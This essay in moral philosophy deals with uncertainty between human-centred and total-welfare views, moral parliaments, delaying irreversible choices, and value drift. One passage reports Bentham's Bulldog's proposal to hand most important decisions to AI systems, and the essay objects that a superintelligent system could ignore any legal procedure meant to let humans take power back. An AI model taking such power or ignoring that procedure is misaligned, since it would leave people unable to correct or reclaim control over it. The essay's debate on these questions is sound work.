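Suppose Ruth can help either all humans or all insects. Helping humans is worth 1 both on a human-centred theory that gives animals no weight and on a theory that adds up all welfare. Helping insects is worth nothing on the first theory and 1,250 on the second. If Ruth is 99% confident in the first theory and 1% confident in the second, helping humans has an expected value of 1 and helping insects has an expected value of 12.5. If she maximizes expected value, she will help the insects even though she is almost certain that they don't matter.

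Larger numbers make this worse, as they did with Sebo's microbes. Bentham's Bulldog cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns readers not to take the figure too literally.

The calculation also works only if different theories measure value in the same units. It is unclear how much insect pain equals the violation of a person's dignity, especially for a Kantian who doesn't add up value at all. One could rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is 1 on each theory. But if there are only two theories, and they disagree about which of two options is better, the theory Ruth finds more probable would then always win, even if little were at stake on that theory and a great deal on the other.

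Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which theories hold seats. Bentham's Bulldog describes one that gives half its seats to the total view, 30% to person-affecting views and 20% to critical-level views, in proportion to how many people would accept each view after ideal reflection. Ruth could assign seats by her own confidence, giving 29 to her principle and 71 to the human-centred view. The number of insects would not give her principle more seats. But if the members only voted, the 71 would win every time, so members also need to be able to trade.

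Trades between moral theories work best when their supporters value different things. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people could keep the solar system for ordinary human purposes and use distant galaxies for whatever turns out to be most valuable, since little in common-sense morality concerns distant galaxies. Both sides would like this better than fighting over everything. Such a division is less useful on Earth, where humans and insects need the same fields. Supporters of some theories also have little to trade with each other. If the best world on the total view contained huge numbers of people below the critical level, a critical-level theorist would consider that world bad, however far away it was.

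### Treating both concerns as basic

Someone might care about humans as such and about all sentient beings, without being unsure about either. Their concern for humans can be basic even if their concern for insects can outweigh it. Railton makes a similar point about personal commitments when he remarks that "strength is not the same as structure". A man can love both his wife and his child for their own sake, though at most one of these commitments can override the other when they conflict. Each is an end for him because he has reasons to help them that don't depend on his other concerns.

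Railton also suggests that several things may be good in themselves, including happiness, knowledge, autonomy and solidarity, and that each may be given a weight. He does not list being human, but his account shows that a theory with several basic values can still allow trade-offs among them.

If Ruth multiplies human welfare by a fixed factor, she needs a factor above 1,250 to put humans first. She could instead hold that every human should have a decent life before anyone spends resources on insects, and that all welfare counts equally after that. If decent lives for everyone took 60% of the world's resources, most of the other 40% would probably go to insects. Under this rule, very large numbers of insects couldn't outweigh a person's claim to a decent life, but the rule would still demand a lot of anyone who hoped for more.

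Ruth did, to some extent, choose the rule to get the answer she wanted, as critics will say, but someone who adjusts a theory of justice to rule out slavery does the same. A better objection is that an additional basic value needs its own support, which in this case comes mainly from the feeling that humans matter as such, and debunking arguments weaken that support. People who still have that feeling after considering where it came from have a reason to keep both values. They can also appeal to sentience when talking to a Martian, which someone who believes only in human importance can't do.

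### Accepting a conclusion but waiting to act on it

Ruth could also accept that her principle puts humans second and refuse, for now, to do anything irreversible about it. Her table supports this when people can still revise later and they are likely to learn something by waiting. It doesn't support doing nothing, because if the principle is true, every year of delay loses 3 units. People who benefit from a delay are also good at finding reasons to prolong it. A slave owner could admit that slavery was wrong and still insist every year that it was too soon to end it. Delaying only the irreversible steps makes such excuses harder, because Ruth would have no reason to put off reforms to factory farms or research on insect pain.

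Bentham's Bulldog questions whether human control is the cautious option, and proposes that we eventually let AI systems make most important decisions, once they are aligned, coherent, well tested and good at moral philosophy. Critics object that we could never take this power back. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control can also become permanent, since people have sometimes kept harmful institutions for very long periods. To let humans regain power, Bentham's Bulldog recommends a legal procedure like a constitutional convention.

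The comparison is only partly fair. Humans who keep power can usually hand it over later, whereas a legal procedure gives little protection against a superintelligent system that decides to ignore it. But keeping humans in charge is cautious only if they remain able to reverse their decisions, and they could set up a dictatorship that nobody could remove, or create a vast number of suffering digital minds before taking those minds' interests seriously.

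### Whether later generations may care about other things

Putting off a decision leaves it to people whose values may differ from ours. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the economist Robin Hanson are both willing to accept this. Goertzel doubts that human values are particularly fragile, because they have always changed and already take many forms. Hanson thinks it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours as ours differ from our ancestors'. He also thinks trying to set up a world government soon to prevent such change would be riskier than allowing it.

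In the LessWrong post *Value Deathism*, Vladimir Nesov compares this attitude to the way people persuade themselves that death isn't bad because it seems unavoidable. Nesov argues that whether we can prevent something and whether it is bad are separate questions. Descendants with other values will shape the future to suit those values, so by our standards it will be much worse than it could have been. Gradual change feels more normal than sudden change, but it can lead to the same outcome.

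One reader of *Value Deathism* objected that calling a future "not ok" and calling gradual change "business as usual" are both value judgments, and asked why Nesov dismissed only one of them. Another thought life in the universe would be doomed if every intelligent species considered its own values so important. Nesov can accept that both are value judgments and still insist that we shouldn't approve of a change merely because we can't stop it. But many people also value letting their descendants make up their own minds. By these people's standards, a future that departs from their other values is not a complete loss.

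It also matters why values change. Nostalgia aside, few people regret that their descendants might learn something and correct a mistake, and in the discussion of the post Nesov allowed that people can come to see that they should have chosen differently. Competition is a more worrying cause. Bostrom has described a future in which only beings that do drab, repetitive work without a break survive. Their way of life would have won because others could not compete with it, without anyone having argued for it.

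Bentham's Bulldog argues that keeping our values fixed for millions of years would require locking them in, which would be as frightening as if the ancient Egyptians had forced theirs on every later society. If we don't lock them in, they will change anyway, and without guidance the values that spread most efficiently will dominate. Bentham's Bulldog would rather have them change through careful moral reasoning by AI systems, even if the results look strange to us. If we would care about something after ideal reflection, we have a reason to care about it now, just as you have a reason not to drink a poisoned drink that you would refuse if you knew about the poison.

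The drink example is persuasive because you already wanted to stay alive and only learned that the drink was poisoned. Moral reflection may instead change what you want. Two people who begin with different basic values could reflect equally well and still disagree, so the outcome might depend on whose reflection the AI continued. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers who disagree about the total view may also disagree about which system reasons well about it.

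If we treat human welfare as basic, the important question is whether our descendants will still care about humans. Music and manners can change without affecting this, but a slow loss of concern for people would matter even if every generation approved of the next. Such a loss could be hard to reverse even if no single step was final, because someone would still have to want to reverse it, for example by calling a constitutional convention to put humans first again.
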